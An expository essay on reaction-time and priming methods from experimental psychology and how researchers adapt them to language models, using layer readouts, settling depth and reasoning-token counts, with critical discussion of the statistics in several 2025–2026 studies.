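# Reaction-time and priming experiments applied to language models

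## How response times and priming reveal hidden processes, and how a language model computes

Mental chronometry is the branch of experimental psychology that studies mental processes by timing them. A person responds to a stimulus as fast as accuracy allows, and the experimenter records the interval, often well under a second. Psychologists learn more from how this interval changes when they alter one part of the task than from the interval itself. They might offer two buttons instead of one, or show a rare word instead of a common one. In priming experiments, they alter an earlier stimulus, the prime, and measure the response to a later one, the target. Psychologists have used changes in response time to infer what they cannot observe directly, such as the order of steps in a decision or the arrangement of words in memory.

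Researchers now run versions of these experiments on language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. The motive is much the same, since many different computations could have produced a model's answer. But a model has no response time in the human sense, so researchers first have to find something else to measure.

### Subtracting one response time from another

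The method began with research on nerves. In the 1840s, physiologists still thought the speed of a nerve signal could not be measured. Hermann von Helmholtz measured it in 1850 by stimulating a frog's nerve at two points, one closer to the muscle than the other, and taking the difference between the two delays.

The Dutch physiologist Franciscus Donders applied the same method to thought in *Die Schnelligkeit psychischer Processe* (1868), "The Speed of Mental Processes". He counted twelve events between a stimulus and a response, from the first effect on the sense organ to the movement of the hand, but he could not measure how long each one took. Subtracting his estimate of the time spent in the nerves left less than a tenth of a second for perceiving and deciding, and he could not tell from the data whether these took any time at all. He therefore decided to "interpose into the process of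 physiological time some new components of mental action", in the translation on the Donders Institute's *Biography F.C. Donders*, and measure how much longer the response took.

In one set of experiments, a person called out a vowel in front of a recording cylinder and Donders repeated it as fast as he could, while a tuning fork marked the time on the same recording. When he knew beforehand which vowel was coming, he needed 201 milliseconds on average. When it could be any vowel, he needed 284. He reasoned that the harder task contains everything in the easier one plus two further acts, recognising the vowel and choosing the matching response, which together took the extra 83 milliseconds. To separate them, he added a task in which any vowel might come but he responded only to *i*. He could prepare his mouth to say *i* in advance, so he had to recognise the vowel but not choose a response.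 This took 237 milliseconds. Recognition therefore took 36 milliseconds, and choosing took the remaining 47.

Donders worried that distraction inflates averages, so he repeated the calculation with the fastest response in each task. The total drops to 67 milliseconds and the split reverses, with 42 for recognition and about 25 for choice. The finding that the extra acts take time looks secure, but the way the time divides between them does not, at least from three series that one man completed in a single evening.

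A deeper problem with the subtraction method is that it assumes what psychologists call pure insertion, meaning that adding a step to a task leaves all the other steps unchanged. Donders had made a similar complaint about Helmholtz's work on human skin. He compared it to expecting someone who does a few errands in a room to leave by a third door after exactly the same time, whichever of the other doors they entered by. *Modern Mental Chronometry* (Meyer, Osman and colleagues, 1988) recounts how the same objection later applied to the subtraction method. Laboratories that used it got inconsistent estimates for the same mental step, depending on the practice and mental set of the people tested. Oswald Külpe published a damaging critique in 1893, and for half a century few researchers compared simple and choice reactions.

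### Effects that add and effects that interact

In *The discovery of processing stages* (1969), the American psychologist Saul Sternberg proposed a way around the problem. In his additive-factors method, the experimenter varies two features of a task, called factors, in every combination. The task otherwise stays the same, with no steps inserted or removed.

Suppose the response passes through two successive stages, factor F affects only the duration of the first, and factor G affects only the duration of the second. Response time is then a sum,

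RT(F, G) = u(F) + v(G),

where u and v are the contributions of the two stages. It follows that changing F must cost the same number of milliseconds whatever the level of G. Take some invented numbers for a task with printed words. A clear, common word takes 550 milliseconds. Blurring the print adds 60, and using a rare word adds 80. If blur and rarity act on separate stages, a blurred rare word should take 690. If it takes 740, the factors interact, and Sternberg's rule is that they then influence at least one stage in common.

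In experiments, print quality and word frequency have additive effects. People respond faster to clear words than to degraded ones and faster to common words than to rare ones, and neither effect changes the size of the other. Yap, Balota and colleagues (2008) describe this as one of the most robust findings in research on visual word recognition. By Sternberg's logic, people deal with poor print and word rarity in different stages of processing.

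The method drops pure insertion but keeps other strong assumptions. The stages must not overlap in time, and each must finish before it passes a result to the next. In 1979 James McClelland described a "cascade" model in which activation flows continuously through several processes at once. He showed that it can produce additive effects without any strict sequence, and can also produce interactions between factors that act on different processes. In *The meaning of additive reaction-time effects* (2013), Sternberg writes that additivity supports the hypothesis of separate stages but does not imply it. He adds that in all the working alternatives so far, additive effects still come from distinct processes that different factors influence selectively. It is uncertain whether those processes run one after another. This fits the more general aim of *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and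 the use of pure and composite measures* (Sternberg, 2001), which is to find parts of a process that an experimenter can change one at a time. That aim does not require measuring time, so in principle it applies to any system in which an experimenter can vary some factor and measure the effect.

### Nurse and doctor

In *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971) combined both lines of thought in a small experiment that gave later researchers many of their methods. They used the lexical decision task, in which a person judges whether a string of letters is a real word. Their twelve subjects, all high school students, saw two strings at once, one above the other, and pressed "yes" if both were words and "no" otherwise. The non-words were pronounceable and resembled real words, such as MARB.

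Half of the word pairs were strongly associated, such as NURSE and DOCTOR or BREAD and BUTTER. The experimenters made the other half by shuffling the second members, which gave pairs like NURSE and BUTTER. The same words therefore appeared in both conditions, so neither length nor familiarity can explain a difference, and the correct response was "yes" in both. The students took 940 milliseconds on average for unassociated pairs and 855 for associated ones, and eleven of the twelve were more than 30 milliseconds faster on associated pairs. They also made fewer errors on associated pairs (6.3 per cent, against 8.7 per cent for unassociated ones), so there is no sign that they responded faster by being less careful.

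A second group of twelve had to say whether the two strings were of the same kind, both words or both non-words. Responses were slower overall, but they were still 117 milliseconds faster for associated words than for unassociated ones.

Psychologists call this effect semantic priming. In the version that became standard the prime appears first and the target follows, and the priming effect is the difference between responses to the same target after a related prime and after a control prime. (People also tend to reuse the grammar of a sentence they have just heard, which is a separate kind of priming.)

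The experiment also allows a subtraction in Donders' style. Students took 904 milliseconds to reject a pair with a non-word on top and 1,087 milliseconds when the non-word was at the bottom. Meyer and Schvaneveldt proposed that people check the top string first and stop if it is a non-word. If so, the difference of 183 milliseconds estimates the time it takes to accept one word.

They were much less certain why association helps. Retrieving a word might send excitation to its neighbours in memory, or memory might work more like a magnetic tape, on which nearby locations take less time to reach. Comparing the two words' meanings might also have played a part. They had no test that could decide among all three explanations. They also noted that the effect does not show that people retrieve a word's meaning in order to judge whether it is a word. If associated words are stored close together,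 the second is quicker to reach even when the reader retrieves only the fact that it is a word. The 85-millisecond effect is solid, but an experiment that reproduces it in a model leaves the same questions open.

### From text to probabilities

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that dates from 2017. A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position, using information from other positions and weights fixed during training. In models that continue a text, only earlier positions contribute. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (Li, 2022) studies BERT, an older 12-layer model that instead fills in missing words and can use the text on both sides of a gap.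 The vector at a given position after a given layer is the model's internal state at that point.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one column for each token in its vocabulary. This gives every token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. A single run from input to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the program picks a token using these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

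Researchers usually work with the logarithm of a probability. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | context),

and its unit is the bit. A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, a word with probability 1/8 has 3 bits, and one with probability 1/1,024 has 10. Each halving of the probability adds one bit. If a word consists of several tokens, their surprisals add up to the surprisal of the word. Priming is easy to express this way. If "doctor" has a probability of 1/64 after an unrelated prime and 1/8 after "nurse", its surprisal falls from 6 bits to 3, and the priming effect is 3 bits. (These numbers are invented too.)

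A word can have high surprisal without being odd or hard. After "she bought a", hundreds of nouns fit well, so each gets only a small share of the probability. Comparing different target words is therefore risky, and the shuffled pairs of 1971 are still a good design to follow. When a question has two candidate answers, researchers can compare those directly. For example, in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) ask for the capital of Illinois and subtract the log-probability of the tempting wrong answer, Chicago, from that of the correct answer, Springfield. A positive result means that the correct answer has the higher probability, which is all researchers mean by a model's "preference" for it.

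### Reading and changing the internal state

A psychologist has to infer the intermediate steps of a process from its result. When a model's weights are available, a researcher can record every number computed at every layer, but the difficulty is interpreting them.

The logit lens is a simple attempt. It takes the state at a middle layer and treats it as if it were the state at the last one, applying the model's own final normalisation and vocabulary matrix. In the notation of Hu and colleagues, the probabilities at layer ℓ are

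p = softmax(Norm(h_ℓ) W_U),

where h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ and W_U is the matrix that turns states into token scores. At the last layer this gives the model's real output. At earlier layers it gives the distribution that the model would have produced had the computation stopped there. The method is somewhat brittle, because nothing in training requires a middle layer to use the format of the last one, and information may be present in a form the lens does not pick up. The tuned lens adds a small trained correction for each layer. Hu and colleagues applied both methods to the models that had a ready-made tuned lens and got similar results.

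To build a probe, a researcher collects a model's internal states for many examples, labels each example with some property, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the state. One probe that Li describes receives the states for the phrase "New York City" within a sentence and predicts what type of name it is, in this case a location. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the states contain information about the property, but this doesn't show that the model uses that information to produce its answer.

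To test whether an internal state affects the output, researchers change it partway through a forward pass, let the remaining layers run, and check the result. They might erase a direction found by a probe, or copy in the state from a run on a different sentence. If erasing the supposed trace of "nurse" also removes the advantage for "doctor", that is causal evidence that the trace contributes to the priming effect. Reaction-time research on humans has very few comparable methods.

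### Why a stopwatch is of little use

A standard language model applies the same stack of layers to every token, whether the next word is obvious or obscure, so its computing time doesn't reveal priming. Suppose a researcher gives a model "nurse" and records how long it takes to compute the probability of "doctor", then repeats the measurement with "bread" as the prime. If each word is a single token, both inputs go through the same layers and the same number of multiplications. If the researcher then subtracts one time from the other, as Donders would, only noise remains, even if the two probabilities differ a thousandfold.

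Response time also depends on the chip, on how many other requests the server is processing in the same batch, on the length of the input, and above all on the length of the output, since every new token needs its own forward pass. The amount of work per token is usually fixed, but there are exceptions. "Early exit" systems stop at a middle layer once the prediction there looks good enough. Other systems have a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check, which speeds up predictable text, though the time saved depends on how often the two models agree. Engineers use these methods to run models more cheaply, and a researcher who timed such a system would have to separate their effects from anything the model does with the stimulus.

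Researchers therefore use substitutes for response time, or latency proxies.

The oldest measure is the output probability, usually expressed as surprisal. It needs only one forward pass and no access to the model's internals. Expectation-based theories of sentence processing also give a reason to connect it with time, since they hold that people spend more effort on words they did not expect. But surprisal describes only the finished output, and very different computations can produce the same probability.

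Settling depth is meant to capture the route a model takes to its answer. The researcher applies a layer readout such as the logit lens at every layer and finds the earliest one from which the readout keeps favouring the same answer. If the readout of a 12-layer model favours Chicago up to layer 7 and Springfield from layer 8 onwards, the settling depth is 8. It would still be 8 if the readout had briefly favoured Springfield at layer 3 before returning to Chicago. Hu and colleagues call their version "time to decision" and count only the correct answer. If the model never comes to favour that answer, they assign the last layer, so a failure gets the same score as the latest possible success. "Time" here is a metaphor for how early in the layers the answer becomes readable, since every layer runs in any case.

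The third proxy is the number of tokens a reasoning model writes in intermediate steps before it answers. Here the amount of computation does vary. A question that takes 2,000 reasoning tokens uses ten times as many forward passes on reasoning as one that takes 200, and the count does not depend on the speed of the chip. This proxy is the closest of the three to a response time, and researchers have used it to adapt the Implicit Association Test, a timed sorting task for stereotyped associations. But training also affects how much a model writes, so a long text may reflect either a hard problem or just a trained tendency to check everything twice.

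### From a measured difference to a hidden process

Whichever proxy they choose, researchers argue in the way Donders did. They set up two conditions that differ, as far as possible, in one respect only. They measure the same quantity M in both and take the difference,

effect = M(condition 1) − M(condition 2),

and from the effect they infer something about a process inside the system. In 1971 the conditions were associated and shuffled pairs, M was response time, the effect was 85 milliseconds, and the claim was that retrieving one word from memory affects the retrieval of the next.

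The argument can fail if the contrasted conditions also differ in length or familiarity, or if M responds to something other than the process in question, as measured response time does to server load. The last step, inferring the process from the effect, is most often the doubtful one, because several processes can produce the same effect. When "nurse" raises the probability of "doctor", the context has certainly changed the model's prediction. The model may have related the meanings of the two words, or it may only have picked up that they often occur close together in text. Surprisal would drop in the same way in both cases.

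## The layer at which a model's answer settles

Hu and colleagues used layer readouts to compare how a forward pass and a human decision unfold. They asked models for the capital of Illinois, for example. The study covered 18 language models, two vision models and six domains. The language models ranged in size from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 12 layers, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers.

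### Springfield against Chicago

Most of the questions have a correct answer and a more intuitive wrong one. *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing* (Hu, Lepori and Franke, 2025), an earlier version of the same work, uses 42 countries and US states whose capital is typically not their largest city. In one task the model continues "The capital of Illinois is". In another it first reads both cities as options, in either order. In the animal task, the model has to say what type of animal a whale is, and the intuitive wrong answer is "fish". In the gender task, the model reads that someone in a certain profession is somebody's grandmother and has to continue with "woman" or "man". The syllogisms include arguments whose validity conflicts with what people believe about the world. In the sixth domain, vision models sort altered or degraded images into 16 categories,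 and no single wrong answer stands out.

For comparison, the language models also got items without a strong rival. A salmon, for instance, is a fish and looks like one.

The comparison of the two answers' log-probabilities works at every layer ℓ as it does at the output. The log-odds of the correct answer over the wrong one are

Δ(ℓ) = log p_ℓ(correct) − log p_ℓ(wrong),

where an answer of several tokens counts by its first token only. Here is an invented series for the Illinois question in an eight-layer model, in natural logarithms:

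| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds of Springfield over Chicago | −0.4 | −1.0 | 0.3 | −1.6 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The readout leans towards Chicago, switches to Springfield at layer 3, switches back, and favours Springfield from layer 6 to the end. The time to decision is therefore 6. (The formula that Hu and colleagues print for this measure, in the version of May 2025, has a maximum where their wording requires the earliest layer. The value of 6 follows the wording.)

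Their other measure, "change of mind", is the reversal from the wrong answer to the correct one. One way to measure its size is by the swing from the lowest point to the end, here from −1.6 to 2.6, or 4.2. At layer 4 the readout gives Chicago about five times the probability of Springfield, and at layer 8 it gives Springfield more than thirteen times the probability of Chicago. The two measures can vary independently. If Chicago had only a tiny lead up to layer 5, the time to decision would still be 6, but there would be very little early preference to reverse.

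### When the wrong answer leads

Hu and colleagues found that on questions where one would expect people to feel a conflict, models tend to favour the wrong answer first and the correct one later. The earlier version shows this in detail for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters recalling capitals. The tempting wrong city leads in the intermediate layers, and the correct one overtakes it in later layers. Naming both cities in the question made little difference, except that the 7-billion-parameter model became slightly more confident in the correct one.

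Animal categories produced much less competition. Only 6 of the 19 animals are atypical, and both models and people got nearly everything right.

Hu and colleagues also examined how the reversal happens. They passed what each layer adds to the internal state through the vocabulary matrix to see whether the layer raises one answer's score or lowers the other's. The layers that favoured the correct answer did so by raising its score. They found no layers that mainly lowered the wrong answer's score. People may have to suppress the intuitive answer to such a question, so the resemblance to human conflict does not extend to this part of the process.

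The model also may not "consider" Chicago, even if it appears to. Readouts from early layers lean towards common words, and a famous city could lead for that reason alone. The items without a rival help to exclude this explanation, as does a control in which the model reads only "The capital", with no state named. However, Hu and colleagues plot the control values without including them in their analyses. Even a real early preference for Chicago need not mean that an intuitive stage is followed by a separate corrective one. A single process that gradually combines "Illinois" with "capital" could favour the larger city partway through, much as a cascade of overlapping processes can produce human response times that resemble those of a strict sequence.

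Larger models make fewer mistakes, but Hu and colleagues found that they do not always look more human in this respect.

### Predicting how people respond

The second experiment tested whether the model's layers help predict human accuracy and response time beyond what its final output predicts. This required human data on the same questions. For the capitals, the researchers had 56 people type the answer and another 41 choose between two cities by pressing a key. For the animals, they used an existing experiment that had recorded the mouse movements of 108 people on their way to an answer.

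In the earlier version, the baseline regression predicts the human measure from four properties of the final output and all their interactions. The properties are the entropy of the distribution (how widely it spreads its probability) and the correct answer's rank, log-probability, and log-odds against the wrong answer. Hu and colleagues then added one layer measure at a time, such as a sum over all layers or the layer with the largest jump, and tested whether the fit improved. For response times and other signs of effort, they used only correct responses.

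Many of the layer measures improved the fit, and which ones helped most depended on the task. When people had to produce the capital, measures of the model's confidence in the correct answer alone improved predictions of accuracy the most, the strongest with F = 43.5. When people chose between two cities, measures that compare the two answers did best (F = 25.3 for accuracy and F = 13.0 for response time). Hu and colleagues had predicted this shift, reasoning that a person who sees both options only has to decide between them. In the animal task, the largest improvements were in predicting response time and the moment when the computer mouse accelerated most.

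These F values measure how detectable a gain is, not how large it is, and they are probably too favourable. A model has one value per question, however many people answer it, so 56 people and 42 capitals supply about 2,350 responses but only 42 different values of any layer measure. The regressions allow for some people being slower than others, but not for some questions being harder in ways the model's measures miss. The baseline already uses 15 coefficients for the four output properties and their interactions, with only 42 capitals or 19 animals to fit. Under these conditions, an added measure can look highly significant because it happens to fit a few unusual questions. I therefore put more weight on the predicted shift between the two capital-city tasks than on any single p-value.

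The later version extends the comparison to all 20 models, and measures of change across layers again improved the prediction of human processing over measures from a single layer. Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, give a better idea of the size of such gains, because they test predictions on texts that the regression has not seen. They used ten models and eight collections of English reading times, 81,957 words in all. Their baseline includes surprisal, entropy and the best single middle layer. To this they added a measure they call resolution depth,

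D = Σ vᵢ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁| / Σ |sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁|,

where sᵢ is the word's surprisal in the readout after layer i and vᵢ is the position of that step on a scale from 0 (bottom of the network) to 1 (top). D is the average position of the changes in surprisal, with larger changes counting for more.

People read words with a high D, and the words after them, more slowly than equally surprising words with a low D. Adding D to surprisal improves predictions of reading time only slightly, by 0.00026 units of log-likelihood per word, about 2 per cent of what surprisal itself contributes. The improvement vanished when Riccio and Maturo shuffled the order of the layers, and untrained networks did not produce it. It depends on one collection of texts for the GPT-2 models and on a different one for the Pythia models.

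Riccio and Maturo tried three measures of settling depth: the point after which surprisal stays close to its final value, the layer from which the top-ranked word no longer changes, and the layer with the largest single drop in surprisal. None of them improved the prediction by itself. This does not overturn the findings on capitals, because reading a word is not a choice between two answers. But it suggests that using a single layer as the measure discards much of the little information the layers provide.

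### Solution layer and response time in vision

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) reports a far stronger correlation. Each trial shows two images of one object from different angles and one image of a different object, and the task is to pick the odd one out. The model, VGGT, learned to predict depth and camera position from several views of a scene. Without training on this task, it matched human accuracy, scoring 83.0 per cent against 78.9 for humans on a scale where chance is zero.

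Bonnen and colleagues checked which of three images was least similar to the other two at each of VGGT's 24 layers. The "solution layer" is the earliest layer at which this comparison gives the correct answer and keeps giving it at every later layer, so it measures time to decision in layers. The method compares internal states with each other, so it needs no vocabulary readout.

Human response time rose by about 31 milliseconds per layer, from a mean of 3,238 milliseconds in the fastest group of trials to 4,240 in the slowest, with a correlation of r = 0.796. But the reported regression has 17 residual degrees of freedom, so the correlation was apparently calculated from 19 averaged points. Averaging removes most of the variation between trials and makes almost any steady trend look strong. When Bonnen and colleagues controlled for the model's confidence, the partial correlation was 0.159.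 Its p-value, around 3 in 10 billion, would be impossible with 19 points, so the partial correlation must have been calculated from individual trials. It implies that the layer explains about 2.5 per cent of the variance in response time that confidence does not.

So the solution layer carries some information about human timing beyond confidence, but much less than 0.796 suggests. Bonnen and colleagues caution that the match may arise because the same trials are hard for both people and the model, not because both solve them the same way. People solve these trials with a series of eye movements, while VGGT makes a single pass.

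### Late settling as a sign of effort

In the studies so far, settling at a late layer is associated with difficulty. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, treat late settling as a sign of useful effort in reasoning models. They apply a readout at each layer for every token the model writes, and measure how far its whole distribution is from the final layer's using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. A token settles at the first layer where the divergence is 0.5 or less. They call a token deep-thinking if it settles in roughly the last 15 per cent of the network (layers 31 to 36 of 36, for example). A response's deep-thinking ratio is the share of its tokens that are deep-thinking.

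This measure is looser than time to decision, because a token counts as settled once its readout has come close to the final distribution, even if it then moves away and returns. In the invented series above, Springfield's brief lead at layer 3 would count as settling.

Chen and colleagues collected 25 responses per question on three sets of competition mathematics and one of graduate-level science. They sorted the responses into five bins by deep-thinking ratio and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the bins. Over eight model variants and four tests, the average correlation with accuracy was 0.687 for the ratio, 0.605 for the best measure of the model's confidence, and −0.594 for response length, so longer responses were usually less accurate. The 32 correlations for the ratio ranged from −0.657 to 0.976, and 30 were positive. With only five points, however, a correlation has to exceed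 about 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and only 12 of the 32 do.

It is also unclear what the ratio measures. In Chen and colleagues' example, words like "and" and "is" settle early, while the results of calculations and the final answer settle late. A response padded with connecting phrases would therefore have a low ratio regardless of the quality of its reasoning. Since long responses also tended to be wrong, the ratio may partly measure padding.

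The ratio has a practical use either way. Chen and colleagues estimated it from the opening of each response and abandoned the unpromising responses. This matched or beat the accuracy of a majority vote over all responses, using about half the compute.

### Depth reached and computation spent

That saving comes from writing fewer tokens. A deep-thinking token takes as much computation as any other, because an ordinary model runs all its layers for every token. A person's reaction time measures how long the response took, but settling depth isn't related to time or to the amount of work.

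The same caution applies to the "timestep" in Mamba, a language model that is not a transformer. Mamba computes a timestep for each token, which regulates how strongly the token changes the model's running memory. Despite the name, a larger timestep does not make the model run for longer. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026) reports that these values help to predict reading times beyond surprisal, and that on their own they account for at most 22 per cent of the variance.

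Some models actually vary how much computation they spend on each token. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) built a language model that sends tokens through the same stack of layers repeatedly. After each round, a small added network gives every token a value between 0 and 1. Tokens whose value falls below 0.0001 stop for good, and the rest go through another round. The model learned to spend more rounds on tokens it predicted badly, without any labels marking tokens as easy or hard. It used up to about 10 per cent less computation than a version with a fixed number of rounds, with similar accuracy in predicting text. The size of the saving partly reflects the researchers' choice to push down the lowest tenth of the values during training. They did not compare the number of rounds with human response times, although the number of rounds reflects computation the model actually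 performed.

Repeating layers also lets researchers see what happens after an answer has settled. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, ran Huginn for 32 rounds and Ouro for four. An intermediate answer often matches the final one while the scores behind it keep changing. Suppose answer A leads B by 2 points and C by 5. If later rounds add 3 points to every answer, the order stays the same. If they add 4 points to C alone, C still trails A by 1. Adding those 4 points to B instead would have put B ahead of A, so the size of a change does not by itself determine whether the answer changes.

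Luo and Yu calculated how much earlier an answer could have been known to be safe from later changes, given which answers those changes favoured and how far behind each one was. On 32 questions from each of two tests, the answer was safe earlier by 22.5 to 34.4 per cent of the total depth, in addition to the gain from ignoring shifts common to all answers. The calculation needs the completed run, so it cannot be used to decide when to stop a model. It does show that an answer can become stable before the computation finishes, even in a model whose depth can vary.

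Direct comparisons with human timing come from vision. In *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023) trained networks that update their state over many time steps, and added up each network's uncertainty over those steps. The total tracked human response times in four tasks, though the networks were never trained on human times. In one task, the network judges whether two dots lie on the same object. Activity spreads from the dots until it fills the object, and the total is higher when the dots are farther apart, as human response times are. Goetschalckx and colleagues excluded transformers, partly because in their view transformers have no dynamics over time to measure. Hu and colleagues' approach depends on treating layers as a substitute for such dynamics.

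The total uncertainty is still not a stopping time. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) comes closer, with a vision network whose processing time varies with the image. This time correlates with the median time people took to label the same images, and the correlation does not depend on a few very slow images. Among the fastest 60 per cent of images it is 0.150, lower than over the full range, as expected when the times vary less. The human times are also a rough measure, because people clicked on one of ten labels arranged around the image, and finding the label and moving the mouse probably added about a second to each response.

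## The length of written reasoning compared with human response time

Researchers studying reasoning models can count tokens instead of layers. *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025) compares the number of reasoning tokens with the time people need for the same problems. An early version covers four kinds of problem, and the version published in the journal PNAS in November 2025 covers seven. The journal printed three critical letters in the following months, each with a reply.

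### Seconds and tokens on seven tasks

Two of the tasks are arithmetic, one with numerals and one in words. The others are syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about short physical and social scenes, and visual puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each ARC puzzle gives examples of coloured grids before and after a transformation, which the solver must work out and apply to a new grid.

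De Varda and colleagues measured human response times in milliseconds and counted the models' reasoning tokens. This gives two numbers for each problem, the average human time and the length of the model's trace, which is the text it writes before its answer. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, whose weights are public, and five other open-weight models gave similar results. Studies that use this method usually take the logarithm of both numbers, so that an increase from 200 to 400 tokens counts as much as one from 2,000 to 4,000.

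A correlation within a task runs over its individual problems. It shows, for example, whether the syllogisms that take people longest also get the longest traces. The correlation across tasks reduces each task to its average time and average token count, which leaves seven points. The mean correlation within tasks was 0.57 and the correlation across tasks was 0.97, according to Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. (This is Yueqing Hu, who also wrote one of the three letters, and not the Hu of the study on capitals and layers.)

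The mean of 0.57 covers a range of 0.34 to 0.89 across the seven tasks (Davidson 2026, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*). For ARC alone, *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang 2026) reports rank correlations of only 0.16 to 0.30, calculated from the public data on five reasoning models.

### How much seven averages can show

The correlation of 0.97 is unlikely to be due to chance. Even with seven points, the usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.80 to almost 1. But the tasks differ in much more than how hard they are to think about. A sum fits on one line, while an ARC puzzle consists of several grids and people construct the answer by editing cells. The slowest quarter of failed ARC attempts involved a median of 79 edits, so the human times include a good deal of time spent clicking.

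MIT News' *The cost of thinking* reports that human response times and model reasoning were both shortest for arithmetic and longest for ARC. A simple count of the characters or grid cells in each problem would probably also rank arithmetic lowest and ARC highest, and with only seven tasks, these extremes largely determine the correlation. The interval around the correlation also assumes that the tasks are independent and drawn at random from a larger population, but two of them are arithmetic and the list wasn't chosen at random.

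Hu and Wang left out ARC and used two different models, finding a correlation of about 0.89 across the other six tasks. The same calculation now gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.99. This doesn't cleanly test ARC's influence, because the models changed too.

Averaging raises the correlation between human time and trace length, as it did for VGGT's solution layer. Davidson had 1,854 people look at pairs of invented social media posts and choose which was more likely to violate a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 pairs, and six reasoning models judged the same pairs. For single decisions, human time and trace length correlated at 0.15 to 0.19, so trace length explains 2 to 4 per cent of the variance in human time. Davidson then grouped the pairs by the kinds of offensive language in the two posts, which gave 28 combinations with an average of nearly a thousand decisions each. The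 correlation between group averages was 0.85 to 0.93.

Both figures are correct. The higher one is the relevant figure for judging which kinds of choice take longer, but it gives very little information about how long a particular person will spend on a particular pair.

### Longer questions and harder questions

People also take longer when there is more to read, and a model may write a longer trace for a longer question even if the question doesn't require more reasoning. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) addressed this problem. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later "They had to make it seem like part of the act." The solver has to choose between two events that might have happened in between: Alec jumped up in front of everyone,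 or his phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation.

Arthur collected answers from 120 people on 160 such items. The length of an item alone correlated with human response time at 0.669. Arthur therefore used partial correlations, which measure the relationship that remains after length has accounted for what it can in both variables. If x is the token count, y the response time and z the length of the item, all on a log scale,

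r(x, y without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)].

Suppose reasoning tokens and human response time correlate at 0.50, and length correlates with tokens at 0.40 and with time at 0.67. Only the 0.67 resembles a real result. The partial correlation between tokens and time, controlling for length, is then 0.34, so about half of their shared variance would have come from length.

With this control, seven reasoning models had correlations between 0.23 and 0.55. After allowing for noise in the human averages, the strongest model explained about 35 per cent of the explainable variance in human times. However, DeepSeek-V3, a model without special training in reasoning, also reached 0.20 when asked to think step by step. DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.33, but 160 items are too few to establish a difference between the two. Some of the agreement may therefore come from ordinary language modelling,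 with harder questions getting longer discussions.

Arthur also noticed that a single run is a noisy measure. With 25 runs per item and some randomness in the choice of tokens, the correlation for OpenAI's smaller open-weight gpt-oss model rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Most of the studies here use one run per problem, which may make their correlations too low.

### Whether models have merely learned how long to write

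The letter *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* (Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple explanation for the original correlations. Training data pair hard problems with long demonstrations, so a model may have learned how long solutions to each kind of problem usually are. It would then write more on hard problems even if it didn't need the extra tokens to solve them.

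Vankov and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning traces that gpt-oss-120b wrote on six of the tasks, and in one condition removed the traces entirely. Accuracy hardly changed in five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as many tokens for two-digit sums as for one-digit sums, although people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues compare this with the case of Centaur, a language model that other researchers had proposed as a guide to theories of human cognition. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur repeated 256 digits perfectly, which ordinary people cannot do.

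De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length reflects several dimensions of complexity. A long trace for "2 + 2" need not contradict this, because the model may write a minimum number of tokens for any problem and more for harder ones.

The accuracy test is also limited, because reasoning models solve practically all of the arithmetic problems and a longer trace can barely improve their score. Arthur found that more reasoning did raise accuracy on the hardest third of the abductive items. Still, if a model answers some problems just as well without a trace, its token count on them partly measures optional work, as a person's response time does when they check every sum twice without getting more answers right.

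Hu and Wang examined the arithmetic more closely, comparing addition and subtraction, sums without a carry and sums with one, problems with two numbers and with three, and one-digit and two-digit numbers. Across numerals and words, two model sizes and three effort settings, the models used more tokens on the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. These should be counted as 16 comparisons, because the same problems appear under all three effort settings and the settings hardly affected the length of arithmetic traces. The 16 agree in direction, but Vankov and colleagues objected to the size of the difference, and a small increase for two-digit sums fits both sets of results.

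In the same data, people were reliably slower on problems with a carry when the numbers were written as numerals (p = 0.007), but not when they were written as words (p = 0.26), and gpt-oss-120b showed a similar pattern. Hu and Wang take this as evidence against a general habit of writing at length. The evidence is rather weak, because a significant effect in one format and a non-significant effect in the other do not establish that the two effects differ.

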